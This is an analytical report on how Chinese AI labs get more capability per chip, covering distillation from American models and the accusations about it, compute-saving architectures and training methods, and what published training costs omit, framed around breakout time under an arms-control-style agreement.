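A lab can reach a known capability with less compute partly by learning from the model that got there first. American companies and officials argue that this accounts for much of what looks like Chinese efficiency. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that observers had wrongly taken Chinese labs' rapid progress as evidence that innovation can get around export controls, when the progress depended "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". If Anthropic is right, part of the efficiency advantage would disappear whenever Chinese labs had no stronger model to copy.

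### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems, and keeps the good answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. Fine-tuning the student on these answers makes it more likely to answer as the teacher did. Most developers then train the student further with reinforcement learning.

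In the original technique, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal these probabilities in full, so outsiders have to work from the text alone. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, therefore prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

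Copying saves compute because the developer of the copied model (the "teacher") has already spent the compute to search for good answers. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, a lab that relies on reinforcement learning must generate about 100 attempts to get one success to learn from. A teacher that has already learned to solve such problems can supply a good answer in one or two. The teacher's developer also ran the experiments that showed which tasks and scoring methods worked.

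DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, into several smaller ones using about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's count. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times as much. But the comparison exaggerates the saving, because DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5 and other models that their developers had already pretrained. Distillation replaces some post-training, but most of the earlier compute is still needed.

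### The accusations and China's denials

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they had mainly tried to copy Claude's skills in coding, using tools and carrying out long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

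In April, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in just over six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the administration had accused Moonshot of using "covert" but not necessarily illegal methods to build Kimi K3 with the help of Anthropic's Fable.

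On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as writing that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. They alleged that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models. They thought the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" but, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, did not allege that Beijing directed them.

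China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Commerce Ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory.

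The table converts Anthropic's counts of exchanges into tokens, using Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The September figure for Moonshot comes from *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) and may include the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

| Lab | Accusation | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
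| DeepSeek | February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | 23 million | 230 to 575 billion |

For comparison, Olmo 3's developers used a fine-tuning set of about 20 billion tokens. Lambert therefore thinks the amounts attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's would make a negligible difference.

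Lambert also describes paid access as a way for labs with more money than chips to get extra compute, but the amount of chip time is fairly small. If a teacher model had 100 billion active parameters, generating 400 billion tokens would take 8 × 10²² FLOP. 2,000 H100s could do this in a little more than a day at 40% utilisation, or in 12 days at 4%. The labs would have gained far more from the quality of the answers than from the use of someone else's chips.

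Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's counts, and its accusations support its campaign for export controls. But there is other evidence of copying. Some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's outputs. Analysts who compare the words and phrases that models tend to use have also suggested that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Neither clue is conclusive, because models can pick up such traces from text posted online.

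The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy is harder to support. The number of exchanges shows how much the labs queried American models, but it is weak evidence of how much their own models improved. CyberScoop reports that the agencies listed Fable 5 among the models Moonshot used for its Kimi models. But Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, only five weeks before Moonshot launched K3, and Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable, as a teacher model, probably had no effect on K3.

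### How much compute copying saves

The best public estimate comes from Epoch AI, which calls its evidence patchy. That evidence includes the models DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Qwen2.5. The table gives their scores on AIME and MATH, which test competition mathematics, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
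| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI finds that distilled models match the MATH scores of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude less pretraining compute, but the saving on GPQA is only several-fold. The 7-billion-parameter student, with less than a fifth of R1's active parameters, keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH and 69% on GPQA. Small models have less room to store facts, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's small "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, are also often worse at recalling facts.

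Olmo 3 gives a broader measure of the savings from distillation. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, and so about a sixth of the training FLOP. Distillation was only one of the improvements in Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats a sixfold saving as the upper bound on distillation's contribution. The mini models also suggest that distillation saves compute. They probably have several times fewer parameters than their teachers, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

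Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. A developer who cares about only one or two skills can save much more compute.

A several-fold saving could explain most of the advantage calculated earlier from benchmark scores. With CAISI's capability lag of eight months, Chinese labs appeared to be 1.4 to 3.2 times as efficient as American labs on the same date. If copying made them three times as efficient, their own methods would be only 0.5 to 1.1 times as efficient as American ones. With Raschka's lag of three months, the same correction would leave their methods 1.4 to 2.6 times as efficient. The correction is probably too large, because American companies also distil their own biggest models into smaller ones, so American efficiency already includes some of the same saving.

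### What a student still has to learn for itself

Lambert's main objection is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which a lab cannot copy. The student model has to learn from its own attempts, because another model's attempts contain steps it would rarely take and are a poor guide to correcting its mistakes. Generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and the student's developer has to pay for that compute. To reason well about many kinds of task, a model also needs many environments, which are simulated settings with tasks to attempt and programs that score the attempts.

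A teacher model can help with parts of this work. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that labs can also use a teacher to write tens of thousands of training tasks. Lambert replies that DeepSeek's use of Claude was too small to be more than an experiment, and that Chinese labs could not afford to use a model like Fable as a grader throughout a large run. He thinks distillation helps most when a lab enters a field where it has little experience, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. After that, the lab still has to go through a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

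A researcher at the AI company Zyphra goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) and argues that losing access to American models would not greatly slow Chinese labs. Copied answers mostly help a model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to take over. DeepSeek's original R1 paper showed that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, although less efficiently. Labs can also pay people to write solutions, as American developers already do through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, and China has plenty of experts who could do this work. Chinese labs prefer to copy models because it is cheaper and quicker.

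Lambert and the Zyphra researcher have built models with distilled data, so they know its limits from experience, but they also benefit if others accept the practice. Their argument is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate. A head start that cuts compute needs several-fold can be very valuable to a lab short of chips, even if the lab could eventually manage without it. According to the newsletter Interconnected, a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies, which have more data of their own.

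### The delays of November 2026

Kratsios predicted in April that companies relying on distillation would find it a fragile foundation as American developers got better at preventing it. Reuters reported the first sign of this on 26 November. Zhipu had not released its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month as planned. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who partly blamed stronger safeguards. A person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed its work too. Constantin reports that Moonshot then turned to Google's and Meta's models, whose latest versions were attractive substitutes for OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

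Moonshot rents computing abroad to train its models, and overseas Nvidia chips were decisive for Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information cited in Cornelißen (2026), *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*. The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, a week before the report, so it is hard to tell what caused the delays. If Moonshot loses access to overseas chips entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more, which would push Kimi K4 to about mid-2027. This forecast concerns access to chips and does not estimate how much distillation saves.

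Zhipu's target had slipped from November to the end of the year, and the sources blamed the new rule for a possible further delay into 2027. The first slip, of one or two months, is therefore the better measure of how much the safeguards delayed Zhipu. By the earlier estimate, American effective compute grows by a factor of about 8.5 to 14 a year, so an extra lag of one or two months is equivalent to dividing effective compute by 1.2 to 1.6. That is much smaller than the several-fold saving Epoch AI estimated.

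This is only a partial test, because the safeguards made copying harder without ending it, and Zhipu could use answers it had already collected. Large training runs often finish late for ordinary reasons, and Zhipu may have lost time preparing for the chip rule before it took effect. The report also rests on anonymous sources. Moonshot's switch to other teacher models suggests that Chinese labs find distillation useful enough to keep doing, and that no single American company can cut them off.

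Zhipu meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, Zhipu will have found its own way to save compute while copying was getting harder. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, and blames export controls as well as the crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would be only two months longer than the average since 2023.

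A clearer test would compare labs that the chip rule affects to different degrees. Zhipu has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips, so the rule should affect it less than Moonshot. If Zhipu falls just as far behind as Moonshot over the next year, the loss of access to American models will be a more likely cause than the chip rule.

### Copying under an agreement

Distillation requires a teacher model that already has the skill. It can therefore speed up a country that is catching up, but it gives little help to one trying to build something more capable than any existing model. In the earlier example, a country with 80,000 H100-equivalents would need a year to build a forbidden system with the reference method. If its labs appeared three times as efficient as that method, negotiators who took this at face value would estimate a breakout time of four months. But if copying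 accounted for the whole difference and no available model had the forbidden capability, the labs would have nothing to copy and would need the full year.

The four-month figure could be correct, or even too long, if a model with the forbidden capability already existed and the country could query it. Epoch AI's point about narrow skills applies because an agreement might forbid one specific skill, such as hacking above a certain level, and copying one skill saves more than copying many. The agreement would therefore need to restrict access to the most capable existing models as well as the training of new ones. Companies can do some of this by limiting who may use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

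A lab keeps the answers it has already collected from a model, even if its access is later restricted or an agreement halts training. Copying from open-weight models is even harder to control. Anyone who has downloaded one can generate as many answers as their chips allow and read the full token probabilities that commercial services hide, without any company seeing the requests. American developers also copy from open models. Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. After a halt, any country with enough chips could use the best open model as a teacher, so countries that started further behind could move close to its level with fairly little compute.

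A distilled model occasionally outperforms the model it learned from. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, which he credits largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company. Anthropic could choose among unreleased versions of Opus to distill from and repeat the process quickly, which an outsider copying a closed model can't do. A country working from open weights would have some of these advantages. Negotiators could reasonably assume that copying gives little help beyond the frontier, but should leave some margin in case it helps more than expected.

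## How Chinese models get more from each chip

Chinese labs publish many of their methods, so outsiders can trace part of the labs' efficiency to particular techniques. Some reduce the FLOP needed to train a model of a given quality, some let chips perform the same FLOP faster, and some reduce the memory and arithmetic needed to run the finished model. Labs call all of these "efficiency", but they have very different effects on how soon a country could train a dangerous system.

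### Mixture-of-experts

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. A dense model runs every token through the whole feed-forward network, while a mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token, and only those with the highest scores process it. Many designs also have one or two shared experts that process every token, so that the others don't each have to learn the same common patterns.

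DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At six FLOP per active parameter, training it on one token takes:

6 × 37 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP

A dense model of the same size would take:

6 × 671 billion ≈ 4.0 × 10¹² FLOP

Training on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the dense model, or 18 times as much.

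Most later models use an even smaller share of their parameters. The table includes figures from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and from Moonshot's reports *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K3* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Training FLOP per token | Ratio of total to active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 2.0 × 10¹¹ | 32 |
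| Qwen3-Next | 80 | 3 | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 7.8 × 10¹⁰ | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,780 | 104 | 6.2 × 10¹¹ | 27 |

The ratios in the table overstate the saving, because a dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably be more capable than V3 after training on the same text. A fair comparison holds either quality or compute fixed. Moonshot held compute fixed when it designed Kimi K2. It kept eight active experts and one shared expert, so the FLOP per token stayed the same, and varied the total number of experts. According to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a set of Chinese study notes, models with more experts had a lower loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token. Moonshot settled on 384 experts, compared with 256 in V3. Extra experts therefore reduce the training compute needed to reach a given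 quality.

This design needs more memory, since the chips must hold every expert even though most sit idle for any one token. The router also has to spread tokens evenly. Otherwise, an expert that scores well early in training gets more tokens, learns more from them and scores better still, while others get none and stop learning. Because the experts sit on different chips, the other chips also have to wait for the one with the busiest expert. Developers used to discourage uneven routing with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each V3 expert's score that affects only the router's choice. After every training step, the software slightly lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones.

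Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each layer and uses 16 for each token. With so many experts, small fixed corrections either overshoot or take too long, as *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains. Moonshot's software therefore uses the distribution of scores in the latest batch to calculate the correction that would give each expert its proper share of tokens.

### Cheaper attention

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights, and adds up the earlier values using those weights. The layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. Chips store the old keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Both the cache and the number of comparisons for each new token grow with the length of the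 text, so the millionth token needs a thousand times as many comparisons as the thousandth.

DeepSeek made each entry in the cache smaller in V2 and V3. The layer stores one short compressed list for each token and reconstructs the keys and values for all its heads from that list. DeepSeek reports about the same performance as with ordinary attention. Kimi K3 also uses a version of this design, and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* calculates that it cuts the cache in each such layer from 49,152 bytes per token to 1,152, a factor of about 42. This reduces the memory needed to run the model but barely changes the FLOP needed to train it.

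Sparse attention, which DeepSeek used in V3.2, reduces how many cache entries a layer reads. A component called an indexer uses little compute to give every entry a rough relevance score, and the layer does the full calculation only for the entries with the highest scores. V4 combines this with a second kind of compression, which merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. In V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 merged entries each, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). Another 20 layers skip the selection but read a cache in which each entry stands for 128 tokens, or about 7,800 entries for a million-token text. V4 also keeps recent tokens in a separate window, because compression loses fine detail that matters most for nearby text.

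DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP and 10% as much cache as V3.2 to generate the next token after a million tokens of text. V4-Flash needs 10% as many FLOP and 7% as much cache. With short texts, however, the model's active parameters account for most of the computation. V4-Pro has a third more of them than V3, so it needs more computation to answer a brief question.

#### Linear attention

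MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot have gone further and removed the growing cache from most layers. These layers use linear attention, in which each head keeps a table of numbers of fixed size, 128 by 128 in Kimi K3. When a token arrives, the layer multiplies its key and value together to make a second table of the same size, then adds it to the first. To retrieve information, the layer multiplies the current query by the table. Ordinary attention can't combine its entries in advance, because the weight of each one depends on how all the keys match the current query. Since the table doesn't grow, these layers do no more work for the millionth token than for the tenth.

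A table with 16,384 numbers cannot store a million tokens separately, so old information blurs together. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, limits this blurring by updating the table in three steps. First, the layer fades the old contents at a separate rate for each of the 128 rows, so some rows can hold information across a long document while others clear within a few tokens. Next, it calculates what the table would return for the new token's key and removes that, so that old and new values don't mix. Then it writes the new value. Moonshot tested this on three artificial memory tasks against a design that fades the whole table at one rate. The version with separate rates did at least as well at every length, and on two of the tasks it reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps.

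Even with these refinements, linear attention can't reliably retrieve an exact word from much earlier in the text, so K3 has a full attention layer after every three linear ones. Of its 93 layers, 69 are linear and 24 are full. The next table shows the cache size for a single request with a million tokens, assuming each stored number takes two bytes.

| Design of K3's 93 attention layers | Cache | Share of one H100's memory |
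|---|---|---|
| Full attention, no compression | 4,571 GB | 57 times |
| Full attention, compressed | 107 GB | 1.3 times |
| 69 linear layers, 24 compressed full layers | 28 GB | 0.35 times |

DeepSeek's older compression method thus accounts for most of the reduction, and linear attention cuts the remaining memory to about a quarter. For texts under about 2,900 tokens, the mixed design needs more memory than compressed full attention because its fixed tables take up over 200 MB per request, regardless of length.

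*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* calls such mixtures a fairly standard choice and cites Qwen3-Next and MiniMax's M1 as examples. But MiniMax went back to full attention in its next model, M2, and DeepSeek chose compression and selection for V4.

More efficient attention saves less compute in training than in use, because labs train mostly on shorter passages. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot trained K3 on passages of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens for most of the main run and used passages of 256,000 to a million tokens only near the end.

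### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips work faster with shorter numbers. Most developers had trained their models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek used an 8-bit format called FP8 for most of the multiplications in V3. This halves the memory the numbers take up and, in theory, doubles the speed of the multiplications.

Rounding errors are the main danger. An 8-bit number covers a narrow range, so the software has to scale each group of numbers to fit, and one unusually large value can push the small ones in its group down to zero. DeepSeek scaled intermediate results in groups of 128 and parameters in blocks of 128 by 128, so that an outlier could affect only its own small group. The H800 also kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip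 after every 128 products. DeepSeek also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. Their loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training, a difference no larger than the random variation between runs.

More recent models store their experts' parameters in four bits. In V4 this mainly saves memory, since current chips multiply a four-bit number by an eight-bit one no faster than two eight-bit numbers. DeepSeek says future chips could in theory do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. Moonshot used four-bit parameters in K3 from the fine-tuning stage onward, according to its launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). Training with the rounding already in place lets the model adjust to it, so it loses less accuracy than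 if it were rounded after training. At four bits each, K3's parameters fit in the memory of about 18 H100s, half as many as at eight bits each.

### Keeping chips busy despite slow links

Mixture-of-experts models rely heavily on the links between chips, which were the H800's weakest point. Each layer must send a token's data to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then collect the results. In V3's training, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation, so chips that alternated between the two would have been idle about half the time.

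DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe to overlap communication with computation. It feeds small batches of text through the model from both ends and pairs one batch's forward pass, which makes the predictions, with another's backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters. It splits both passes into short steps and arranges them so that the chips compute on one batch while sending data for the other. DeepSeek reports that this overlaps nearly all the communication with computation but requires keeping two copies of the parameters. When communication and computation take equal time, perfect overlap can at most double the speed.

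DeepSeek also reduced the traffic on the slowest links. V3's chips were grouped in servers of eight, and the links inside a server carried 160 GB a second, compared with only 50 GB a second between servers. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. The software sent the token's data once to each of those servers, then used the faster internal links to pass it to the chips holding the experts.

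For Kimi K3, Moonshot shrank the data sent to each expert by using LatentMoE, a design Nvidia describes in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Before sending a token to the experts, the layer compresses the token's data from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, and it expands the combined result afterwards. K3 uses 16 experts per token and K2 used eight, but each K3 expert receives half as much data, so the traffic per token in each layer stays the same. Moonshot also copies busy experts onto additional chips so that every chip processes the same number of tokens and none has to wait.

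Linear attention needed special software to run quickly. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply whole matrices, but only about 67 trillion in its general-purpose units. Updating a table one token at a time leaves the matrix units idle. Moonshot's software processes 16 tokens together, which produces matrices large enough to use them. An earlier version still had to do part of the work outside the matrix units, because the fading factors could be so close to zero that dividing by them gave numbers too large for the chip's format. Diogenes describes the fix in *Kimi K3*. The software now limits how far the table can fade in one step, so all of this work runs on the matrix units.

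All these methods raise utilisation, but low precision complicates that measure. H100-equivalents are based on peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, so a lab that trained in eight bits could in principle exceed 100% utilisation.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, taking 3.7 days per trillion tokens. That works out at 34% of the chips' peak 16-bit throughput, or somewhat more if attention's arithmetic is included, compared with a typical figure of 40%. DeepSeek's engineers therefore seem to have achieved roughly normal speed with weakened chips, which is impressive but gives no reason to count an H800 used by DeepSeek as more than one H100.

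### Optimisers and layer connections

An optimiser is the rule that turns the errors in each batch into changes to the parameters. Adam and its variants have been the usual choice since 2014, as Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, noted in a March 2026 talk (李, 2026, *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲*). Adam adjusts every parameter separately. A newer optimiser, Muon, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the change, so that weaker patterns in the errors still have an effect alongside the few strong ones. The model then learns more from each token. Moonshot found that Muon clearly outperformed AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with the same model size and compute. A smaller Moonshot model, Moonlight, had already used Muon to achieve better results with fewer FLOP, according to Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight*.

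When Moonshot scaled Muon up to K2's trillion parameters, some of the scores from comparing queries with keys grew so large that training broke down. Moonshot added a step that shrinks the parameters behind the queries and keys whenever these scores get too high, and named the combination MuonClip. K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss. Such jumps can force a lab to return to an earlier saved copy and repeat days of work, so avoiding them also saves chip time. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4, and K3 uses a version that treats each attention head separately.

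DeepSeek also gets more training signal from each token. In V3 and V4, extra modules predict tokens beyond the next one, and their errors help train the main model. After training, DeepSeek can discard these modules or use them to draft several tokens at a time, which speeds up answers.

Both labs have changed how information passes between layers. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer receives only that total. In a model with 93 layers, this can dilute what the early layers contributed. Moonshot's Attention Residuals let each layer weight the outputs of earlier layers separately. Storing every layer's output would take too much memory, so Moonshot divided K3's layers into eight blocks, and each layer weights the combined outputs of the blocks before it. In Moonshot's tests, models with Attention Residuals needed about 20% less training compute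 to reach the same loss.

DeepSeek's alternative in V4 carries several running totals side by side and mixes them between layers. An earlier form of this idea often became unstable in deep models because repeated mixing could amplify the signal. DeepSeek requires the mixing weights to be non-negative and add up to one in every row and column, so mixing cannot amplify the signal however many layers there are.

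### Moonshot's 2.5-times claim

Moonshot says that K3's "overall scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times K2's. Neurohive gives the clearest account of how the company measured this. Moonshot first retuned the main training settings for the new design, including batch size, learning rate and the number of tokens per parameter. It then compared how each design's loss on text kept out of training fell as compute increased. K2's design needed about 2.5 times as many FLOP as K3's to reach the same loss.

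The 2.5 figure combines gains from several changes. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* credits the architecture alone, but the launch post and the technical report's abstract also mention better training and data. If the gains multiply, Attention Residuals account for a factor of 1.25 and everything else for a factor of two. Any lab could adopt the published architecture, but Moonshot kept its training datasets private, so others may not be able to reproduce the full gain.

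Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is an imperfect guide to capability. The skills that matter most for a dangerous system depend heavily on post-training, which this comparison leaves out. The result could also overstate K3's advantage if its improved training data resembles the test text more closely than K2's did.

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K3 a year later, so the claim amounts to a gain of 2.5 times in a year. That is below the usual estimates for the whole field, which range from RAND's 2.8 to about five times a year. Those estimates don't all measure the same thing, but they give no evidence that Moonshot's methods are improving faster than other labs'. Moonshot measured the gain against its own earlier work, so the claim also doesn't show how K3 compares with American models.

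DeepSeek's figures for V4 allow a rougher comparison. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its main run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It beat V3.2 on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests before post-training. DeepSeek developed V3.2 from V3, whose main run took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4-Flash therefore did better with at least a quarter less compute. The saving at equal quality must be larger, but these figures don't show by how much.

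Neither lab used its efficiency gains to reduce training compute. V4-Pro's main run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times V3's. K3 uses 3.2 times as many FLOP per token as K2. If Moonshot trained both on the same number of tokens, K3's effective compute was eight times K2's, and more than half of that increase came from additional FLOP.

### Cheaper training and cheaper use

The table sorts the techniques by where they enter the breakout calculation.

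| Techniques | What they save | Effect on breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts, Muon, Attention Residuals, better data | FLOP to train a model of a given quality | Reduce the FLOP needed |
| FP8 training, overlapping communication, even loads across chips | Chip time for the same FLOP | Increase the FLOP delivered |
| Compressed caches, sparse attention, four-bit parameters | Memory and arithmetic for each answer | Little direct effect on the main training run |

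The country in the earlier example had a breakout time of one year. Methods that reached the same capability with 2.5 times fewer FLOP would cut that to less than five months. Raising utilisation from 40% to 60% would instead cut it to eight months. A cache one tenth the size would barely change the main training run, though it might greatly reduce the price of long requests.

Models that need less computing to run can still shorten breakout time by freeing chips. Suppose half of a country's chips serve customers and the other half train models. If the computing needed per answer falls by half and demand stays the same, the country can move a quarter of all its chips to training. Training then has 50% more chips and finishes in two thirds of the time. The chatbots would keep working, so the shift would be easier to hide. However, lower prices would probably attract more use, which would occupy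 some of the freed chips.

The division is also less clear for reinforcement learning. Sparse and linear attention let the model make long attempts at a task with less compute, which reduces the training compute for skills that depend on long tasks. After training, the same techniques and four-bit parameters let a country run more copies of a system on the same chips, which matters most if it wants thousands of them.

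## What the published training costs leave out

The best-known evidence for Chinese efficiency is the low reported cost of training. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, and in November 2025 a figure of $4.6 million circulated for a Moonshot model. Both figures are believable for a single training run, but they leave out the cost of the experiments that came before it. Chinese labs have also said much less about which chips they used to train later models.

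### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek added up the hours its H800s had worked and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the total into three stages:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main run on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
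| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Outsiders can compare the hours for the main run with the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that V3's active parameters and token count imply. An H800 has the same 16-bit peak speed as an H100, so at full speed the chips would have delivered:

2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing the first number by the second gives the utilisation of about a third found earlier. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% for H800s. V3 is at the top of that range, which is reasonable for a lab that did most of its multiplications in eight bits. But if DeepSeek had used twice the hours it reported, utilisation would have been about 17%, still within the range, so this check can detect a very large understatement but not a twofold one.

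*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict similar numbers, 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, and concluded that V3 followed the known scaling laws. Its cost estimate was $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper chip time. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu consider plausible, V3's chip-hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. Because dollar estimates depend on the assumed hourly price, chip-hours and FLOP are better measures of efficiency.

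### The experiments before the final run

DeepSeek acknowledged in the same report that its total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment compares versions of a model with and without a component to measure how much the component helps. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later DeepSeek paper, the engineers usually test each technique extensively on small models, do a little tuning on large ones, and then combine everything in a single full run.

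The tests of eight-bit training suggest how much compute experiments can take. The two test models had 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. If the larger one used the same share of its parameters as V3, it had about 13 billion active parameters, and one run of a trillion tokens took about 7.6 × 10²² FLOP. The comparison required one run in eight bits and another in 16, so this single test would have used about 5% as much compute as V3's main run. DeepSeek also tested its compressed attention and its routing method.

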